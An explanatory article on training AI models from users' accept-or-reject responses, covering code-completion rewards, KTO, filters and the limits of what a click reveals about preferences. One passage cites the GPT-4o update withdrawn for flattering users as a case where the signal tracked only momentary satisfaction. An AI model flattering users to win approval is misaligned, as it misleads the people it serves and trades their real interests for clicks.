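# Are users' accept-or-reject responses a sound training signal for AI alignment?

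## What is an accept-or-reject signal, and why train on it?

An accept-or-reject signal is a record of whether a user accepted or rejected something an AI assistant offered. For example, when a programmer pauses halfway through a line of code, the editor shows a suggestion for the rest in grey. The programmer can press Tab to insert the suggestion, insert it and delete it a moment later, or keep typing until it disappears. The editor logs what happened, and the company behind the assistant can use millions of these records to train the next version of the model to offer more of what people accept.

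AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want and what is good for them, and a signal made of people's own choices looks like a natural fit. In 2021, GitHub recorded whether suggestions from its coding assistant, Copilot, stayed in the user's code, and it listed positive and negative examples for its models among the uses of that data. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub's policy has been to train on the outputs that individual subscribers accept or modify, and on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, unless they opt out.

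### The forms it takes

The grey text in the editor is an inline completion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), a study of one company's internal tool, describes the usual design, in which the developer accepts the text with a single keystroke and can still edit it afterwards. That keystroke is easy to log, but the user's other possible responses are harder to handle. Microsoft classifies suggestions in its editor VS Code as accepted, rejected or ignored. Accepting and rejecting both take an explicit action by the user. "Ignored" covers the rest, with a flag for whether the user typed something that conflicted with the suggestion.

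A training pipeline may record an ignored suggestion as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an editor plugin that logs an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user makes any other edit. The plugin would therefore log a rejection if the user spent those ten seconds answering the phone.

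A small classroom study shows how much such rules matter. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) logged 55 students in a first-year programming course as they worked on one problem with a completion tool. On average, a student accepted 18.4 suggestions outright, accepted and then edited 17.7, accepted and then deleted 0.6, and ignored 36.3. The researchers counted everything except outright acceptance as rejection. Calculated from these averages, the acceptance rate (the share of suggestions shown that users accept) is about a quarter under that rule, but about half if every press of Tab counts as acceptance. The researchers also counted typing a suggestion out by hand as acceptance, whereas the RLinf plugin would log it as rejection.

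Agents are models that carry out longer tasks by themselves, and the user reviews their finished changes to files. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the editor highlights each edit, and the user selects Keep or Undo for one change, one file or everything at once. Here a user who does nothing is closer to accepting the edits than rejecting them, because the edits are already on disk and the program runs with them whether or not anyone has looked. If the user stages the files, the routine step before saving a version of the project, the editor marks the edits as kept. An older type of session can also keep edits automatically after a delay, though VS Code's *AI settings reference* lists this as off by default. Developers can also measure what happens later instead of relying on the buttons. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues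 report that the makers of the code editor Cursor track whether an agent's edit persists in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

An agent that requests permission stops before acting, asks whether it may run a command or change a file, and waits for an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from March 2026, described default settings under which the company's coding agent asked before every file write and every shell command. Because the agent waits, there are few missing answers to interpret, but an "accept" in the log need not come from a click. The activity logs that Anthropic offers to organisations using Cowork, another of its agents, record whether each decision came from a one-off answer, a permanent approval by the user, a configuration setting or an automatic script. These logs show what a careful record contains, but they exist for monitoring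 and aren't evidence that anyone trains on them. For Claude Code, Anthropic also lets customers record how long the agent waited for the decision, which gives some hint of whether the person read the request.

How often users accept also depends on the kind of request. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans, so users no longer make many of these decisions.

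Medicine has closely studied how people respond to decision aids, which are older than chatbots. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. A doctor who opened the chart had to accept the alert, defer it, or override it and give a reason. Doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts and deferred another 14.6%. Some of the overrides came with comments such as "already discussed" and "done", so those doctors agreed with the advice. Accepting the alert only put the orders in a basket, and doctors signed about a third of them. Yet doctors who saw the alert placed and signed orders in line with its advice more often than doctors who did not see it (49.9% against 34.6%). A log of accepts and overrides would have missed part of that effect, because some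 doctors followed the advice outside the alert.

Of the forms here, only thumbs up and thumbs down serve no purpose for the user except to give an opinion. The heart that users of Meta's chatbot can leave on a message is similar. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on these hearts in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users left a heart on about 0.1% of messages, and the researchers labelled those messages 1 and all others 0. The zeros therefore include both answers that people disliked and answers that they liked but left unmarked. Developers could instead drop every unrated message, but they would then have only the opinions of people who rate.

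### From clicks to training

A developer can use these records for reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs in each situation. Training repeats a loop in which the policy produces outputs, each output gets a numerical score called the *reward*, and the training algorithm shifts probability toward the outputs that scored well. The user's response can be the reward directly, for example 1 for pressing Tab and 0 for anything else. Cursor trains its completion model, Cursor Tab, on a version of this.

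A click only scores an output that a user has seen, though. To score new outputs, developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict human feedback, and use its prediction as the reward. Meta's reward model takes up to ten turns of a conversation plus the chatbot's answer and estimates the chance that the user will give the answer a heart.

The standard method for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also uses a reward model, but usually trains it on data from paid raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers train the language model to earn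 higher scores.

The preferences are normally choices between two answers. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the answers, and r for the reward model's score. The usual assumption, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states in this form, is

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters actually made.

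The formula needs two items to compare, but a user who presses Tab has seen only one suggestion. Meta's researchers instead had their model predict a yes or a no for each answer by itself. The user still mentally compares the suggestion with whatever they would do without it, but the log does not record that alternative.

### Paid raters and users

The best-known example of the paid arrangement is InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. According to the lecture notes *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), OpenAI screened and hired about 40 contractors, gave them explicit guidelines on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and had them rank four to nine outputs for each prompt.

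A rater in this position is employed to judge. They see the alternatives side by side, and guidelines can require them to consider things a user might not care about, such as harm to somebody else. But the rater did not ask the question and does not have to use the answer. A user knows what they wanted and will find out whether the code runs, but they are busy and see only one output. They press Tab because they want the line, and no guideline tells them what pressing it is supposed to mean.

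Han and colleagues argue that this makes users the better authority, since annotators' preferences are "proxy preferences defined by researchers" and may not match those of the public. That is a fair criticism of raters, but the same team also found a case where the guidelines are useful. Their model for predicting hearts sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom leave a heart on a refusal. Alongside this model, they kept separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both trained on annotators' judgements.

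### The case for the signal

Accept-or-reject signals are attractive because they are cheap to collect. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that large sets of good preference data are expensive and slow to collect, but an editor has to register the Tab key that accepts a suggestion anyway. Users also accept or reject suggestions as part of their work, so the developer doesn't have to interrupt them to ask for ratings, which people rarely volunteer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs up or down, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for feedback can lower satisfaction.

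Accept-or-reject responses are also plentiful. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's completion model handles over 400 million requests a day. Many of those requests lead to no visible suggestion, so the number of usable responses is smaller, but it is still far more than any team of contractors produces.

The argument most relevant to alignment is that the data contain the judgement of real users. Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated environments, and the team behind Cursor's agent observes that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Real users bring their own tasks, unfinished files and odd habits. They also have a reason to choose with some care, because a programmer who accepts a broken function has to debug it. A rater paid by the task may lack that reason. GitHub says that training on interaction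 data from Microsoft employees brought meaningful improvements, such as higher acceptance rates in several languages. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such training encourages acceptance.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give better evidence that users have information that a model lacks in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They collected complaints that people had made in real conversations and asked two models to revise the faulty answers, with and without the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, a strong AI judge picked that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller, so an automated grader could not simply have replaced the user. However,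 an AI judge also decided which problems counted as fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. The feedback also consisted of written complaints, which convey far more of what a user knows than a click does.

Approval also seems to go with continued use. Han and colleagues found that new users who marked a ten-percentage-point higher share of messages with a heart on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and users may return without being well served, but it suggests that the hearts are not just noise.

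### Five things one click might show

Lambert describes preference data as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about, because nobody can write down human preferences precisely enough to optimise them directly. A click could be a proxy for at least five things, each requiring a stronger claim than the one before.

1. The act: the user pressed Tab, or let the suggestion go.
2. Momentary satisfaction: the suggestion looked good to them at that instant.
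3. A preference: they would rather have it than their outside option, which is whatever they would do if they turned it down, such as typing the line themselves. A preference that an observer infers from the choice is a *revealed preference*.
4. An *endorsed preference*: they would stand by the choice when informed and after reflection.
5. Welfare: having the suggestion makes their life go better.

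Suppose the programmer presses Tab to accept a line that calls a popular code library. They may do it out of habit, without being satisfied with the line. Or the line may look fine but take longer to check than to write, so they would have preferred no suggestion. They may prefer the suggestion, but change their mind on learning that the library has a security hole. A student with an assignment due at midnight might endorse the choice with full knowledge and still be worse off for never having learned to write the line.

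Whether a user accepts a suggestion depends partly on circumstances. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that chose when to ask the model for a suggestion, which raised the acceptance rate in a code editor from 18.4% to 34.2%. The filter used signals such as typing speed and file navigation, but not the code itself. Better timing can explain the increase without any improvement in the model's knowledge of programming.

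Whether accept-or-reject responses are a sound training signal depends on how reliably each item on the list leads to the next. The answer can differ by product and by what the developer claims. For a tool meant only to save keystrokes, it may be enough that users accept a suggestion when they prefer it to typing. Someone who claims that the same training aligns a general assistant with its users needs the chain to hold at least as far as endorsed preference. In the case of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users, the chain held only as far as momentary satisfaction.

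## How is a model trained on acceptances and rejections?

The most detailed public account of this training is Jackson and colleagues' September 2025 description of Cursor Tab, the completion model in the Cursor editor. SpaceX has since renamed the editor Grok Build, according to Smith's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (2026).

The model runs every time the user types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts the user's next edit, then shows either the prediction or nothing. Cursor wanted fewer wrong suggestions because they distract people. Making the model better at programming only partly helps, because even a perfect programmer couldn't tell what someone who has just opened an empty file is about to write. Training therefore has to teach the model when to show nothing as well as what to write.

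### The reward and the update

Jackson and colleagues explain the method with a simplified reward. The model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. A *policy gradient* algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the average reward goes up. The algorithm relies on this theorem:

gradient of the average reward = average of [ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

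Here s is the state of the user's code, and a is the model's action, which is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion. R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action. The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely.

Each acceptance or rejection therefore adjusts the model's weights slightly. An acceptance makes the suggestion more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and a rejection makes it less likely, with a strength of 0.25. In this basic version, showing nothing earns a reward of 0 and leaves the weights unchanged. The model still learns to hold back, because rejections lower the probability of suggestions and so raise the probability of showing nothing.

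The method also needs some randomness, because the algorithm learns which actions do well by trying them. If the model has stopped making suggestions in a certain kind of file, users have nothing to accept or reject there, so their responses can't show that stopping was a mistake.

The formula averages over actions that the *current* model takes, so data collected before an update may no longer fit. If an update makes the model much less likely to propose whole functions, for example, yesterday's log will still be full of them. Cursor therefore needs on-policy data, meaning responses to outputs of the same model version that is being trained. To get it, the company has to send each new version to users and wait for their reactions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most AI companies release a new model every few months. The Cursor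 team that later applied the method to Composer, the company's coding agent, adds that training on older data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

When RLinf built an open-source version of Cursor's method, it could not use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others, but a user of an editor normally sees only one suggestion. RLinf instead used a version of PPO, an algorithm that works with one answer at a time and limits how much each update can change the model. The team lacked enough real users, so an AI judge scored the completions. A small model's test score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a model about twenty times its size. This is evidence that the algorithm works when the scores are informative, but the experiment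 did not test it on real users' acceptances and rejections.

### When to show a suggestion

The values 0.75 and −0.25 come from a general rule. Let p be the chance that the user accepts a suggestion, and let t be a threshold that the developer chooses. If an acceptance earns 1 − t, a rejection earns −t and showing nothing earns 0, then the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

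This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A model that maximises the reward will therefore show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds the threshold, which is 0.25 in Cursor's example. The model never has to report p, though Jackson and colleagues presume that it learns some internal estimate of whether p is above 25%.

The threshold also sets the trade-off between help and interruption. At t = 0.25, one acceptance makes up for three rejections. At t = 0.1, it makes up for nine, and the model would interrupt far more often. The model can learn about p from users' clicks, but the clicks can't determine t, which reflects the developer's judgement of how bad a useless suggestion is for the user.

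Users disagree about how aggressive a completion model should be. When Cognition, the company behind the Windsurf editor, tested its model on customers, some called it "too aggressive" and others called the same model "not bold enough". Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* explains that the company responded by letting each user choose the level of aggressiveness.

### What Cursor gained

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Almost all of the gain is that users are interrupted less often by suggestions they reject. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying acceptance rates, but if the old rate was 25%, users would have accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 75. With the new model, they would see 79 suggestions in place of those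 100, accept about 25 and reject about 54.

This is still a good result. If Cursor had kept the old model and hidden 21% of its suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, the acceptance rate would have risen by about 27% (1 ÷ 0.79). The new model did at least that well. Since a real filter would also hide some suggestions that users would have accepted, the training probably improved some of the suggestions too.

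However, these figures count suggestions, not code. If the accepted suggestions also became shorter, users got fewer interruptions but less help.

### What the simple reward leaves out

The simple reward encourages shorter suggestions. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose one model shows 100 single-token suggestions and users accept 60% of them. With t = 0.25, it scores 100 × (0.60 − 0.25) = 35. Another model shows 40 suggestions of 40 tokens each, and users accept 35% of them, so it scores 40 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 4. The first model scores higher even though users accepted only 60 tokens of its code, compared with 560 from the second.

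Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, worked out what the reward should measure if the aim is to save programmers' time. Showing a suggestion costs the time to check it, plus any time the user spends waiting for it to appear. If the user accepts, they may still have to edit it, but they avoid writing the code themselves. The suggestion is worth showing only if the chance of acceptance is above

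P* = (checking time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time − editing time).

Suppose a suggestion takes 3 seconds to check and 3 to fix, and the code would take 15 seconds to write. With no waiting, P* is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. A longer suggestion might take 6 seconds to check and 3 to fix but replace 63 seconds of writing, so its P* would be 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. If this longer suggestion had a 20% chance of acceptance, showing it would save 6 seconds on average, but a fixed threshold of 25% would hide it.

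If the code takes equally long to write whether or not a suggestion appeared first, the expected saving works out as

(writing time − editing time) × (p − P*).

Cursor's simplified reward, p − t, has the same form but omits the first factor, so every acceptance counts as saving the same amount of time.

Mozannar and colleagues could not use their full formula in practice because the times are hard to predict. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation. They therefore predicted acceptance instead, then tested whether it could safely guide *which* suggestion to show. They worried that a system that maximises acceptance would tend to offer fragments, because the first line of a correct answer is more likely to be right than the whole answer.

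To check this, they trained a model to predict acceptance from records of GitHub's Copilot, and took 164 Python problems with known solutions. They cut each solution off after every possible number of tokens and found which version the model scored highest. When the model was given only the problem description, the highest-scoring lengths were spread evenly between very short and complete. When it was also given the first one to three lines of the solution, the highest-scoring version ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for over 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was a single token. The researchers note that the predictor was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short. They also didn't train a code model on this reward, so the experiment shows the incentive but not how much it would change a product's suggestions.

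GitHub has since described a similar problem in its product. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, and the company realised that this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the file. (Rewarding length has its own dangers, and an early version of the new training produced long completions with too many comments.)

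Jackson and colleagues write that the reward Cursor actually uses accounts for the size of the suggestion, and for the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there. They don't give the formula, so nobody outside Cursor can check how well it balances a long suggestion against several short ones.

*Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) gives such a formula, for ordinary typing rather than code. The reward is (1 − α)L − β if the user accepts the suggestion, −αL − β if the user ignores it, and 0 if none appears. L is the suggestion's length in characters, α is the effort of reading each character, and β is the fixed effort of glancing at the suggestion, with both efforts measured as fractions of the time it takes to type one character. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward is L(p − α)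 − β, so the model should show the suggestion when p is above α + β/L. With the paper's default values, that threshold is about 19% for a single character and 8% for twenty. Likewise multiplying each reward by the number of tokens reverses the order of the two models above, because the first still scores 35 but the second scores 160.

A better reward doesn't guarantee a better product, though. Chitnis and colleagues trained several models by reinforcement learning on a simulated user who made no typing errors and accepted every correct suggestion. They found no evidence that these models improved the user's typing speed more than a system that simply showed suggestions above a fixed level of confidence. Their tests mostly involved single words, which left little room for trade-offs involving suggestion length, and they suspect that reinforcement learning may improve convenience and satisfaction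 more than speed.

A company can raise its acceptance rate just by making fewer suggestions, and Cognition notes that this could produce a model that only makes suggestions when the answer is obvious. To prevent this, Cognition decided to hold the frequency of suggestions constant and maximize the total amount of code that users accept. It reports that the new model wrote 54% more characters per prediction on average at the same acceptance rate.

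### A filter in front of the model

Developers can also leave the code model as it is and train a small second model to decide when to request suggestions from it. Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered the Copilot extension in 2022 and described such a filter in *copilot internals*. Before calling the main model, the extension computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language, whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. An opening bracket raised the score and a closing bracket lowered it, which makes sense because code is more likely to be finished after a closing bracket. If the score was below 15%, Copilot didn't request a suggestion. GitHub hasn't said what the filter learned to predict, but Jackson and colleagues guess that it was how likely the user was to accept a suggestion.

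Mozannar and colleagues built a more careful filter. They used two weeks of Copilot records from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth of them. Before Copilot generates a suggestion, one model predicts whether the programmer will accept it. If that prediction is too uncertain, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model decides whether to display it. On records set aside for testing, the filter could hide 25% of suggestions, 95% of which users had rejected. About half of the hidden suggestions never had to be generated, which saves computing time.

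A stricter setting hid 53% of suggestions, of which users had rejected 91%. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. Their calculation also contains an error. The wrongly hidden suggestions make up 4.6% of all suggestions, but the formula subtracts only 4.6% of the *accepted* ones. With the same figures and the correct subtraction, the rate would rise to about 38%, and users would lose about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. Users had accepted only 9% of the hidden suggestions, but these are a large share of all accepted suggestions because users accept so few.

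GitHub put a minimal version of this filter into Copilot. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (February 2023) attributes a 6% relative increase in the acceptance rate to improved filtering.

Live tests at JetBrains, another maker of code editors, show the same trade-off. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich et al., 2026) reports that filters raised the acceptance rate by 33–48% across three programming languages. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10–14%, but with roughly 60 to 150 users in each group, that fall was not statistically significant. In a separate test with about 3,500 users, the company added a model that decides whether to generate a suggestion at all. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7%, and the share of completed code fell by a statistically significant 2.4%.

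Filters share another weakness with Cursor's method. Once a filter is running, users respond only to the suggestions it lets through. To train a new filter on unbiased data, JetBrains has to switch the old one off, which makes the product noticeably worse for the users involved, so the company has less data to train on.

Another Copilot team avoided the problem by not using acceptances as the reward. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a model that predicts where in a file the user will want to make the next change. The first version suggested jumps too often, so the team added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model more the closer its prediction was to where the user's cursor eventually went. Users then rejected fewer suggestions and wrote more code with the feature. This reward is available even if the user never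 saw a suggestion, because the cursor always ends up somewhere. It works for predicting a location, but there is no equally simple measure of whether a paragraph of advice matched what somebody needed.

### Learning from single labels

Cursor's method needs a constant supply of fresh responses. A developer with a log of old acceptances and rejections might prefer to train on the log directly, but the standard methods for learning from preferences need pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular one that trains the model without a separate reward model. Suppose a rater preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂ for the prompt x. DPO's loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

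−log σ( β[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] ), where r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, so r is positive when training has made an answer more likely. The constant β controls how far the model drifts from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the other one.

DPO trains on a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, but a log of users' responses rarely contains both an acceptance and a rejection for the same prompt. Pairing an acceptance from one person's file with a rejection from another's doesn't solve this. In the theory behind DPO, the score given to an answer reflects its quality minus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels out when both answers share a prompt. When they don't, the comparison mixes the quality of the suggestions with how well the model was already doing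 on each prompt.

A developer can construct some pairs, for example by treating what the user typed after a rejection as better than the rejected suggestion. This method doesn't work after an acceptance, because the user hasn't written an alternative. Thakkar found that Copilot's extension captured the code around the cursor 30 seconds after every acceptance or rejection, and suspected that GitHub used these snapshots for training.

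*Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, needs only a label of good or bad for each output. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With r and β playing much the same roles as in DPO, the loss for one output is

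λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if the output is good, and

λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] if it is bad.

Training lowers the loss by making accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. For example, when β and both λ weights are 1 and z₀ is 0, doubling the probability of an accepted suggestion lowers its loss from 0.50 to 0.33, and doubling the probability of a rejected one raises its loss from 0.50 to 0.67.

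The reference point z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from the frozen copy. The formula subtracts z₀, so the model gains little from shifting all its behaviour at once and has to learn what distinguishes the good outputs. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer correct for an imbalance between good and bad examples. For data with one good output for every ten bad ones, the researchers suggest a λ_D of 10 to 15 and a λ_U of 1. The weights also act much like Cursor's rewards of 0.75 and −0.25. At the start of training, a suggestion becomes more likely if users accept it more often than λ_U ÷ (λ_D + λ_U), so a λ_D of 3 and a λ_U of 1 give the same 25% threshold. KTO has no built-in reward for showing nothing, so a developer who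 wants the model to hold back still needs a filter, or labelled examples in which showing nothing was the right choice.

KTO also gives little weight to examples where the user's response strongly contradicts the model's own score. If a user accepts a suggestion that the model scores very low, the curve σ is nearly flat at that point, so the example hardly changes the model. This is useful when the user pressed Tab by accident, but harmful when the user was right, because the model then learns little from a correct but difficult example.

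In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. It still beat DPO on one 7-billion-parameter model after the researchers removed 90% of the good examples. They also trained a model with KTO on only one output per prompt, which is closer to what an editor records. KTO had 72% less data than DPO in this test. An AI judge preferred the KTO model's answers to reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends KTO to diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right.

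These experiments support KTO as a way of learning from unpaired labels, but the labels did not come from people using a product. Ethayarajh and colleagues took datasets in which a judge had compared two answers, then labelled each winner good and each loser bad. The judge had read the losing answer and thought it worse than the other, whereas a rejection in an editor's log may be a suggestion that nobody read.

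## What can an acceptance or rejection reveal about what a person wants?

A user who turns down a suggestion does something else instead, so their response can reveal at most which of the two they preferred. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) build a general method for learning from human behaviour on this idea. They treat each response as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never saw the options listed. To interpret the response, a developer has to work out what the options were and what each would have led to. For example, someone who switches off a moving robot could have left it alone, so switching it off is evidence that they would rather it stop there than finish what it was doing.

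In an editor, the user chooses between the suggestion and whatever they would do without it. The log doesn't record that alternative, so the developer has to guess it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about unseen options can lead to wrong conclusions about what people want. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a similar problem, because people tend to reward or punish a robot based on how its performance compares with their expectations. A user who expects little may give a thumbs up to an answer that a more demanding user would rate thumbs down.

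### The choice as a formula

Jeon and colleagues assume that people usually pick the better option, and do so more reliably when the gap in value is larger. With an extra term for the effort of accepting, their formula becomes

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b[U(suggestion) − U(outside option) − c])).

U is the value of an option to the user. The extra effort of accepting, such as checking the code, is c, which is negative when rejecting takes more effort. How reliably the choice follows value is measured by b. At b = 0 the user is equally likely to accept or reject, and at a very high b they almost always take the better option. The part in square brackets is the suggestion's net value.

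Suppose a tool offers the same ten lines of code to an expert and a novice. The lines are worth 4 to each of them, and accepting them subtracts 0.5. The expert could write something worth 4.5 without help, so the net value of accepting is 4 − 4.5 − 0.5 = −1. The novice could write something worth only 1.5, so the net value is +2. With b = 1, the expert accepts 27% of the time and the novice 88%.

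The acceptance rate therefore measures how much the suggestion improves on what the person would have done anyway. That is arguably the right thing to measure for a tool that is supposed to help. But it misleads a developer who wants to know how good the code is, because the tool will seem to write better code for novices.

The outside option matters less when the developer compares two suggestions for the same user in the same situation. Taking the logarithm of P(accept) ÷ P(reject), known as the log-odds, turns the formula into

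log-odds of accepting = b[U(suggestion) − U(outside option) − c].

If only the suggestion changes, the difference between the two log-odds is b times the difference in the suggestions' values. The developer can then tell which suggestion is better without knowing what the user would have typed. This is a strength of the signal, since training mostly requires knowing which outputs to make more likely in each situation. However, the comparison assumes that c is the same for both suggestions, and it may not be if one is shorter and so quicker to check. The developer also has to pool responses from similar situations, since an editor's log rarely contains two suggestions for the same situation.

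### What more data cannot separate

With enough responses, a developer can measure the log-odds as precisely as they like. But the other side of the equation has four unknowns, and very different combinations give the same answer. Each of these users accepts 88% of the time:

| Situation | b | U(suggestion) − U(outside option) | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice gets useful code | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A careful user gets slightly better code than their own | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
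| A user gets code no better than their own, but rejecting it is a nuisance | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| A user gets worse code than their own, and rejecting it is a bigger nuisance | 1 | −1 | −3 |

In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves a general version of this for people comparing two answers. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing an answer equal a default tendency plus the person's attention multiplied by the difference in value between the answers. This is the formula above with b as the attention and −b × c as the default. Xing shows that for any set of values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly, so a larger dataset or a bigger reward model doesn't help identify the person's values.

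An even split between two answers is hard to interpret. The answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice, such as avoiding a subtle error. The usual training method treats both cases as a small difference in value, although the hidden difference may be the one that matters for safety.

The randomness can also be interpreted in two ways. The expert who accepts 27% of the time at an average net value of −1 may be slipping with every acceptance, which leaves them worse off by 1 each time. Showing the suggestion would then leave them worse off by 0.27 on average. Alternatively, the expert may never slip. The suggestion's value may vary with details missing from the log, and they may accept exactly when its net value is positive. Under the standard assumption about how that value varies, showing the suggestion would leave them *better* off by 0.31 on average,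 ignoring the interruption. Both accounts predict an acceptance rate of 27%, so a completion model with Cursor's example threshold of 25% would show the suggestion either way.

Economists call this difficulty an identification problem. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour does not determine a person's preferences, beliefs and patience unless the researcher adds restrictions. This is partly because, with two possible responses, each situation provides only one acceptance probability but has two unknown values. A researcher can fix one of them, for instance by setting the value of the outside option to zero everywhere. The other value is then defined only relative to the outside option, which may be much better for an expert than for a novice.

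According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), training on preferences can produce useful models, but the learned reward isn't a measure of welfare without further assumptions, and it covers only the kinds of options that people compared.

### How much one response tells

An accept-or-reject response carries at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is more common, the response carries less. When users accept a share p of suggestions, the average is

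H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts, so each response carries about 0.37 bits of information on average. At the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported later, the average falls to 0.19 bits. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so each response to a plan carries an average of 0.96 bits.

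Most of what a developer can learn from permission prompts comes from the rare rejections. At a 93% approval rate, an approval carries 0.10 bits of information and a rejection 3.84. Picking out one of 1,000 possible descriptions of a user's tastes takes about 10 bits, which would require at least 28 average responses. Even a good product can yield little information per response, because an agent that nearly always proposes the right command will get almost nothing but approvals.

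These figures are also upper limits, because some of the variation in people's responses has nothing to do with what they want. Suppose half of a tool's users are like the expert above and half are like the novice. Each response carries 0.98 bits, but only 0.30 bits about which kind of user gave it. Xing describes the extreme case, in which a person pays no attention and answers at random, so that each response carries a full bit but reveals nothing about their preferences.

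A developer needs many more responses to identify the better of two answers when people's attention is low. Suppose one answer is better by 1 unit of value, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 responses if people's attention is 1, but over 300 if it is 0.1.

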